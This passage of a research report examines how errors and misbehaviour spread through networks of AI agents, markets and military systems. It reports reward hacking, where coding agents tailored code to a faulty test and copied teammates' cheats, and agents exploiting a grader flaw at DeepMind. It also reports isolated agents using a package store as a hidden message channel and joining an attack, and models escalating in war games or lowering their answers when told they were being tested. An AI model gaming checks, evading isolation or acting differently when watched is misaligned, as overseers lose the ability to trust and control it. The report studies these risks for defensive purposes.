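Evidence from other simulations is mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models priced an asset close to its true value and produced only weak bubbles, but that their strategies varied less than people's. Accurate pricing makes a market more stable, but traders with similar strategies can all make the same mistake at once.

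*Machine Spirits* (2026) compared 15 language models and found that their behaviour varied widely. Markets that mixed different models could swing sharply without any outside shock, and agents that made more money sometimes made prices less stable. A regulator who required a mixture of models could therefore not be sure of a stable market.

Shared information can have much the same effect as a shared model. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* simulated a market and varied how many of the documents that agents looked up were the same for everyone. The overlap led the agents to herd. Firms with different models may still buy news and data from the same few companies.

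The closest test of Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. In their experiment, AI investors in a fund each decide whether to withdraw their money or stay. The paper compares language models with Q-learning, a simpler method in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward.

When the fund's investments had some chance of failing completely, the Q-learning programs withdrew too often, because a few bad outcomes had taught them to avoid staying even when it was the better choice. They also coordinated well, so they tended to withdraw at the same time. This can happen without a shared supplier, because separately trained programs can all learn the same excessive caution.

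Language models handled the risk of failure well, but they were hard to predict when the right choice depended on what others would do. Copies with identical instructions formed different beliefs about the other investors, so some withdrew and some stayed. This is evidence against the simplest version of the monoculture worry, that copies of the same model will always make the same decision. The copies agreed much more when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund's health, because the signals helped them form similar expectations of one another.

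All of these markets are small and artificial. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation, warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises. Still, whether AI traders herd in these simulations depends on the type of AI, its instructions and its information, so any general claim that they do or don't is hard to defend.

### How much finance leaves to AI

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of financial firms said they already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures suggest that firms rarely let AI act entirely without human approval.

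The 2% is a share of uses, not decisions. A fraud filter that blocks payments by itself counts as one use, though it may make millions of decisions a day. The survey is also two years old, and AI agents have become far more capable since. A third of the uses in the survey came from outside companies, and the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named.

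Regulators have mostly concluded that the danger is plausible but hard to measure. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misprice the same risks, and that similar trading models could make firms sell together under stress. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, had raised similar concerns in November 2024. In October 2025 it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. In a speech in November 2025, a Federal Reserve official said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

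### The price of variety

The obvious remedy is for firms to use different models, and the earlier formula can estimate how much this might help. In the earlier example, 100 banks each have a typical error of £10 million. If errors at banks using the same model have a correlation of 0.9 and all the banks use one model, their combined error is typically about £949 million. If the banks divide equally among five models whose errors are unrelated, it falls to about £425 million. But if errors at banks with different models still have a correlation of 0.6, closer to what Kim and colleagues measured on résumés, it falls only to about £813 million.

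That smaller gain would disappear if using five models instead of the best one made every bank's errors just a fifth larger. The combined error would then rise to about £976 million, slightly worse than with a single model, and each bank would also make worse decisions on ordinary days. Using different models is worthwhile only if they fail in different ways, so a regulator would need to measure their shared errors before requiring variety. Counting suppliers isn't enough, as the Google and Writer models show.

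A second model is more useful as a fallback when a supplier's service goes down. The bank then needs only a model that is running, even if it makes many of the same errors. Keeping one ready costs money, because staff have to test it and practise switching. If one large supplier failed and hundreds of banks switched to the same alternative within minutes, they might overload it, just as traffic from frozen servers overloaded the working ones at Microsoft.

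Financial firms are unlikely to buy a wide enough variety of AI models on their own, because much of the benefit goes to other firms. Nagaraj and Lee derive a version of this result for cyberattacks, in which firms spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger when trouble at one firm can spread further.

### Supervising the shared suppliers

Regulators have begun to supervise the suppliers directly. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. That November, European regulators named 19 technology companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector. This designation allows the regulators to inspect the companies and recommend changes. Britain has a similar law, under which the Treasury can designate critical suppliers.

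These rules came mainly from worries about outages, cyberattacks and poor recovery plans. They suit a failure like Amazon's outage in October 2025 quite well, but they suit a shared misjudgement less well, because a supplier can run its service without any downtime while giving a thousand banks the same bad estimate. To find such an estimate, regulators would have to test the model on financial tasks and compare its errors with those of rival models. This requires expert staff and access to models that suppliers change every few months.

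Nagaraj and Lee propose an easier first step, in which each firm would record the underlying AI model that each of its agents depends on. Two agents on different models would then be considered safer together than two on the same model. Regulators who collected these records could see how much of a market relied on a single model. They still wouldn't know how similar the different models' errors were, but they would know where to start testing.

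Suppliers could also release each new version in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its updates, starting with a small share of financial firms. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, this lowers the floor by exposing a smaller share of agents to a bad update. Firms that receive the new version later would have to keep using an older model, along with any flaws the new version fixes. A staged release also catches only errors that show up quickly. A model that underestimates losses in a housing crash could pass every stage and reach all its users years before a crash exposed the error.

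## Experiments on how errors spread between AI agents

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI agents that worked together often copied faults in one another's work instead of catching them. The rate varied a great deal with the model, the task and whether anyone had already accepted the faulty work. Agents could protect one another by checking work before building on it. A staged release of an AI model depends on similar checking, because it protects later users only if the first ones notice the model's mistakes.

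### Cheating that agents copied from teammates

The largest set of experiments comes from Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, whose *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with six models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. All were preregistered: Vaid fixed the design and the main comparisons before collecting data. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked, so there were closer to 12,000 separate agents.

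Each agent had to write a short program and could run a set of tests on it. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to make the faulty test pass, for example by making it return the wrong answer the test expected. A detection program flagged suspicious code, and language models that didn't know what the agent had seen confirmed each case.

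When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, which an automatic check had marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence, which accurately told teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

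The outcome depended on what the agents saw. The figures below are all for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
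| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label | 76% |
| A cheat with no label, and one warning | 15% |
| A cheat with no label, and two warnings | under 3% |

Although the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a third of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it. Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as permission, and they often gave acceptance as their reason. But a cheat also gives a working method to an agent that has no honest way to pass, which would explain why rejected cheats spread too. If so, a team should keep rejected work out of the shared record. Vaid suggests testing this, and recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

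The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent started the new problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents may therefore be an easy way to clear a learned fault, as long as the files don't contain the faulty work.

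Models also differed widely. When they could see a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mawer (2026) got a similar result in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* after planting an approved cheat in a code repository and running Anthropic's Claude Code there 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it, so the fault would still have been there for the next agent. Claude models aren't always safer. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

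### From 44% to a branching ratio

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% in that later round.

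These figures give a tentative branching ratio, the average number of further cheats that each cheat causes. Six agents see each cheat. On average, about 4.5 of them are live agents and the rest are planted honest ones. If seeing the cheat raises each live agent's chance of cheating by 42 percentage points, one cheat would cause 4.5 × 0.42, or about 1.9, further cheats. On this estimate, cheating should keep spreading, because the ratio is well above one.

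This calculation overcounts cheats. When an agent with three cheating neighbours cheats once in a round, the calculation counts that cheat three times, once for each neighbour. It also counts four cheats when an agent cheats in four consecutive rounds, though a branching ratio should count only the first.

Many of the cheats probably weren't copies. In the first round after the planted cheat, only its six neighbours, about 3% of the live agents in a network, could have seen it. Yet 11% cheated, so most of them must have had another reason. Vaid noticed that some agents had cheated before any neighbour did, and ran a separate experiment to find out why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The faulty test was therefore a common cause of cheating across the network, alongside copying.

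The growth in cheating gives a lower estimate of about 1.4 per round, based on a rise from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But this estimate too mixes copying with agents that started cheating on their own or continued cheating. On a second problem, which accounted for a third of the networks' submissions, only the planted agents cheated, so the ratio was zero even though the model and the kind of network were the same. Like the ratio for power lines, which varies with the weather, the branching ratio for AI agents probably depends on the conditions, and no single value applies to them in general.

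The study doesn't allow a proper estimate, mainly because every network contained a planted cheater. Researchers would need matching networks without one, so that they could count the agents who first cheated after seeing a particular cheat and subtract the number who would have cheated anyway. They would also need to know how long a round takes in real work to judge how much time people would have to respond. Vaid plans to release the results for each agent, which should at least show how many repeat cheats the totals include.

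### Twenty-seven minutes at DeepMind

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but at Google DeepMind one arose without being planted. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the company's account of a run in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After almost an hour, when the group had correctly solved 37 of them, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and the grader wrongly marked the other 34 as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

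The platform automatically added every proof that passed the grader to the library, so agents looking for good techniques found false proofs instead, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Automatically accepting proofs that passed a check again seems to have caused much of the damage. Vaid mentions a case study, apparently of this group, in which some agents reported the cheating to the others but had no tools to stop it.

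The cascade of 14 cheating agents is about the average size we would expect from a branching ratio of 0.93. But the group had run out of problems, which may have ended the spread early, so the true ratio could have been well above one.

Twenty-seven minutes is about half the time Amazon's engineers needed just to find the source of their October 2025 outage. An automatic stop could have acted sooner, but choosing its trigger would have been hard. The group's rate of solutions only about doubled after the discovery, from roughly 0.65 a minute to 1.26, so an alarm set for large swings would not have gone off. A better sign was that the group was suddenly solving the problems left until last, presumably the hardest, faster than the early ones.

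### Honest mistakes

A well-trained model can refuse to cheat because cheating breaks a rule, but an honest mistake is harder to stop because the agent passing it on hasn't detected it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humor. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

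That is a loss of only about 6% per rewrite, which a person checking any single step could easily miss. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and some facts probably disappeared because the new style had no room for them. A better model would slow the loss but might not end it, because each rewrite started from the previous version rather than the original.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a group comes to believe something false by planting one false claim in groups of agents and counting how many repeated it or relied on it. A typical claim might be that a program needs a certain version of a software package. They described the spread with two numbers: β, the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ, the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it.

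| Layout of the group | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around a central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| In successive layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| In layers, with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Linked directly to one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The δ column shows that an agent had at most a one in forty chance per round of dropping the false claim, so these groups hardly corrected themselves.

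In this model, a rare error grows at first if βρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the pattern of who reads whom can multiply a message. If everyone reads everyone else, ρ is the number of agents minus one. In a hypothetical group of five with β = 0.37, βρ is 1.48. Because δ is a probability, it can't exceed one, so the error would spread at first even if every agent forgot it after each round. Asking these agents to reconsider more often wouldn't be enough. The group would need fewer links or a lower chance that a false claim gets through each one.

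The rule can miss errors in a strictly one-way chain, where ρ is zero because no agent receives anything from later agents. An error can't grow by looping back through such a chain, but it can still travel from the first agent to the last, as happened with the news articles.

### Checking the work between agents

Xie and colleagues also added a layer to the message system that traces each claim back to its origin and intervenes when a doubtful one starts to spread, without changing the layout of the group. It prevented the false claim from taking hold by the end in at least 89% of runs. The layer has to recognise doubtful claims, however, and if it relies on an AI model similar to the agents', it may miss the same mistakes they do. Voting has the same weakness, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

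Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, compared ways of organizing AI agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone and in small teams, on six sets of tasks. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work, and in others the agents debated with one another, with or without a coordinator.

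The best-known result is that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated ones only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, based on how much text the agents produced. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Errors did not spread among the separate agents, because they never saw one another's work. A final step joined their answers without comparing them, so each mistake went into the result.

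The effect of a coordinator depended on the task.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% solved | 63% solved | Better than a single agent |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% solved | 28% solved | 17% solved |

Kim and colleagues explain that an analyst can study a company's filings, news and operations separately and then combine the results, whereas each planning step depends on the one before. All the layouts had the same computing budget, and teams on planning tasks used much of theirs on messages. Many repairs in critical services look more like the planning task. For instance, Amazon's engineers had to restore the leases on their servers before new network settings could get through.

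Xie's group and Kim's group seem to disagree about central agents, since the false claim reached every agent in Xie's centralised layout. The difference may depend on whether the central agent checks the work it receives. A coordinator that examines each result can stop a mistake for the whole team, but one that accepts the mistake will pass it to every agent. Because the team relies so heavily on the coordinator's checking, this is a sensible place for a fixed rule or a human reviewer.

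### Feedback and shared faults

These experiments kept the agents and their links fairly simple. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to change the structure of the networks in critical services. Because companies can copy software agents cheaply, there may be far more of them, and they will exchange information faster and with more partners than people do. An update to a widely used model could also connect or disconnect a great many agents at once. Past some point, adding a few more agents or links can change how the whole network behaves, as in the paired networks of power stations and computers.

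Agents that learn as they go add another difficulty, feedback, because each one changes the conditions that the others have to adapt to. A simple learning program that is guaranteed to settle on the best strategy when it learns alone may cycle through strategies forever when several copies learn together. In theory, larger groups can become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in leading AI systems in early 2025, and most of the evidence comes from small abstract games.

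Hammond and colleagues also warn that agents running on the same few models share weaknesses. A shared weakness can make agents more likely to copy one another's mistakes too, because an agent with that weakness is unlikely to question them. Vaid's main experiments had this problem because hundreds of copies of one model read one another's work.

Hammond and colleagues suggest forcing agents to pause when their behaviour crosses a set limit, returning agents to an earlier strategy, and staggering updates to the most important systems. Pauses would have suited the DeepMind case quite well, because delaying a proof does no serious harm, but they suit a power grid much less.

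### From test teams to deployed agents

Agents at different banks or grid operators don't normally read one another's code, and their owners set different permissions and lose money from different mistakes. This should remove many of the routes that faults took in Vaid's networks, and a mixture of models should weaken other routes. If half the live agents in those networks had refused to copy, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, the rough estimate of 1.9 further cheats would have fallen to about 0.95, just below the threshold.

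Vaid's agents were also unusual in that they couldn't pass honestly. Most tests in real software are right, and an agent that can succeed honestly has less reason to copy a cheat. But companies do set targets that their staff can't meet, and an agent rewarded for closing tickets or completing trades may have the same problem. Deployed agents can also do far more harm. A false claim that leads a test team to a wrong answer may lead a maintenance agent to switch off the wrong server.

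Agents that are meant to be isolated can also find ways to communicate. Russo describes an incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were working in separate computing environments that should have isolated them completely, but they used a shared store of software packages as a message board and passed over 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on an outside service unrelated to their tasks. An experiment with a fixed list of six neighbours would not have included the package store as a route between agents.

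The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from this incident that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, others are likely to follow. It treats spread from agent to agent as only one of two main pathways, so the number of agents involved doesn't give a branching ratio here either. It recommends monitoring a group with different models from those in it, ideally from another family.

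Russo's collection of software changes written by AI agents is still the closest thing to field evidence on accidental faults. Russo used the links between open changes that touch the same files to calculate how often a fault would have to cross a link for the branching ratio to reach one. The required rate was below 5% in 13 of the 2,731 repositories, and those 13 held 42.5% of all the changes. This calculation may overstate the danger, because the links built up over seven months and no repository had more than 139 changes open at once.

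The rate of one in twenty isn't comparable to Vaid's 44%, because Vaid's agents looked at their neighbours' answers to the same problem, while two changes to one file may be unrelated. Russo tried to measure the real crossing rate by planting faults in 20 pairs of recorded changes and replaying them. He rebuilt 17 pairs, but none gave a usable result, because agents had written the changes before the faults were planted, so the replays couldn't show how an agent would react to them.

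He now proposes using live agents. An agent would update its copy of the code, bringing in a planted fault, and then finish its own task. The researchers would repair the original fault and run a hidden test on the agent's work. If the error was still there, it would have spread into the agent's own work. The crossing rate would be the share of trials in which this happened.

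## Military systems that escalate before commanders can intervene

Opposing militaries' automated systems can trigger one another because each reacts to what the other does, even though they don't share work as the AI agents in those experiments did. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, has warned for a decade that such reactions could escalate a conflict before commanders on either side can intervene. He calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. No known war has started this way. The evidence comes mainly from accidents with older automation and from games in which language models play national leaders.

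### How a flash war could grow

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) sorts weapons by how people control them. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack, a supervised one keeps attacking unless somebody stops it, and a fully autonomous one attacks without anybody being able to step in. The danger depends heavily on how long it takes to correct a mistake. Suppose an air defence battery mistakes friendly aircraft for enemies and can fire every ten seconds. If a person has to approve each launch and notices the mistake after the first, the loss is one aircraft. If the battery fires by itself and the crew need two minutes to stop it, the loss could be twelve.

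A flash war requires both sides to have systems that can escalate before commanders intervene. For example, a patrol drone might mistake a fishing boat for a missile launcher and fire at it, and nearby enemy ships might automatically fire back at the drone's base. Commanders on both sides would see incoming fire without knowing how it began.

The branching ratio now depends on both militaries. Suppose one side's systems fire an average of 0.8 shots for each shot they detect, and the other side's fire 1.5. Each full exchange multiplies the number of shots by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the shooting grows even though the first side fires fewer shots than it detects. If an exchange takes ten seconds, one mistaken shot leads to about 240 shots per exchange after five minutes, as long as the ammunition lasts. The first side could stop the growth by firing fewer than 0.67 shots for each one it detects,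 but it would need the enemy's figure to calculate that limit, and the enemy keeps its software secret.

In the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange stopped the fall in prices by pausing trading for everyone. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", a point he repeats in Foreign Policy (2018). A commander can switch off their own side's systems, but that leaves its forces exposed if the enemy keeps firing. The stock exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, whereas deaths are irreversible and may give both governments a reason to keep fighting after the machines have stopped.

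Enemies also try to make each other's systems fail by hacking them, feeding them false data or exploiting predictable behaviour, and they compete on speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described militaries having to go faster to keep up, as trading firms did.

This kind of escalation requires automated systems whose attacks would lead the other side to retaliate. A ship's gun that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the enemy's systems little new to react to. The risk is much greater if the ship is also allowed to automatically attack the aircraft or base that launched them.

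### Petrov's false alarm and the Patriot batteries

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He thought a real first strike would use more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

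The warning system was ordinary automation. Petrov had only minutes, but that was enough to compare the warning with what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start. An automatic response would have followed its programming, and the programmers hadn't foreseen that sunlight could trigger a warning. We can't tell whether a different report from Petrov would have led to war, because his superiors might have had doubts too. Scharre notes that they could have called Washington on the hotline, but a denial would have meant little, since the Americans would also have denied a real attack.

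During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people had a similar chance to reject a machine's mistake and didn't. American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the electronic check that should have shown it was friendly had failed. A crew facing such a missile can't wait long to be sure, because they may be its target. Scharre thinks the operators misunderstood a complex system and partly trusted it too much.

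The two aircraft accounted for 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Yet the error was very rare per encounter. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, so batteries may have had millions of chances to make this mistake. Patriot crews had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

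Scharre argues that human control still limited the damage, since operators halted the system once they saw something was wrong. A fully autonomous battery could have repeated the mistake. The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, but the system's error had led the pilot to fire on friendly forces.

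### Language models in simulated crises

Neither case involved AI, so they don't show whether AI systems would be more or less likely to escalate. Researchers have tested this by having language models play crisis games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now very old, ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.

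None of the models showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the game, even when it began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%. Escalation often jumped suddenly, which would make it hard for a supervisor to know when to step in. There were no human players for comparison, but Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious.

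Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same war game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models simulating such teams. In the game, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and in the second move a new AI weapon misfires and kills some of the militia. Players had no nuclear option.

The models behaved like the experts in many ways. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Both newer models were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically, but all three models were also more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. The models were poor substitutes for a group of human players because their simulated discussions had little real disagreement, and describing the players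 as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in which three models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was unintended.

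At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times through an accident |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their escalation after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference.

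The accidents are the closest thing in these games to a flash war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that two of the three all-out wars came from the accident rule and that both games ended immediately, so neither side could explain or react. This weakens any claim that the models chose all-out war. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions near the top of the scale, where an accident could do much more harm.

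Later tests found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 nuclear policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models threatened to do so in 8% to 22% of answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

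The gap exists partly because players in a long game have many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. That is half the rate Payne found, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, including its hostile opponent, and from differences between the models.

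The answers in Jensen and colleagues' study were also unstable. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, its answers included both a nuclear threat or attack and something milder. A commander who asked for advice twice could therefore get two very different recommendations. Language may also matter. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

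### Whether the games apply to real systems

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that military wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models is evidence about the models and very little evidence about how a real crisis between people would unfold. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because the famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much of the private doubt about using them never reaches the training data.

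Payne agrees that the scenarios are artificial and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues offer a better defence of these studies, which is that models may still advise the people who make those decisions. Panda and Reddie's explanation partly supports this, because a model that advises a real general will have learned from many of the same books as the models in the studies. But a deployed system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might behave quite differently. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its users have set it up.

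A model could look restrained in a safety test and be less restrained in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. When the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7, and all 20 models gave lower scores.

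These games are evidence that some models escalate readily under pressure, which could raise the branching ratio, but they don't show how much time people would have to stop a flash war. A turn ends when both players have moved, however long that takes, and no human commander is trying to intervene.

### AI in targeting, air defence and nuclear warning

AI already helps militaries choose targets. The Pentagon's Project Maven can pick out possible targets in drone images and video. In February 2024, US Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its work at every step.

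It is hard to establish how carefully people check the targets that military AI systems identify. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the officers are right, a person approved each strike but often had little time to find a mistake.

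In Ukraine, some attack drones use machine vision to keep following a target after jamming cuts their radio link. A person usually chooses the target first but can't call off the attack once the link is gone.

Air defence is more automated but, as far as public accounts show, uses less AI. The Patriot missile system and the guns that protect warships have modes in which they fire unless someone stops them. Militaries accept this because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. These modes have traditionally followed fixed rules about a target's speed, height and direction. These systems come closest to acting without human approval, but they are mostly defensive.

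*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American nuclear warning systems as semi-automated and explains that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. For example, better software might have recognised the sunlight that the Soviet warning system mistook for missile launches in 1983. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so developers would have to rely on tests and simulations, and the software could fail in a way they hadn't simulated.

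According to NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. Integration could mean anything from maintenance planning to missile warning, and governments keep most of the details secret. There is no good public evidence that any country lets AI decide on a nuclear launch.

### Promises to keep people in control

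In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the two countries' leaders. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

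In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to decide could keep to it while relying on an AI system that had wrongly reported an attack, with no officer like Petrov to question the warning first.

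By late 2026 the promises still stood, but much of the arms control around them was gone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February without a replacement, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, describes agreements on AI and nuclear weapons as more promising than many other kinds. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that both Washington and Beijing might accept.

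Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments now need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. An existing practice suggests what one could look like. To protect against a fault in either type of sensor, the United States tries to confirm a missile warning with both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. If the same AI model interpreted the data from both, a single mistake could make them falsely agree, so a useful rule would require each to be analyzed separately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such weaknesses.

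Promises about nuclear weapons also don't cover the drones, ships and air defences that would probably be used in the first minutes of a flash war. For these, Biden and Xi agreed only that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In 2021 Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 deal that set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships and aircraft at sea. Such rules could keep armed drones further apart and make a mistaken first shot less likely, though they couldn't pause a battle.

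## Whether people can take over from automation in time

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk, non-military AI systems so that people can oversee them. It is less clear whether people can do what the law expects in the time they would have.

### What Article 14 requires

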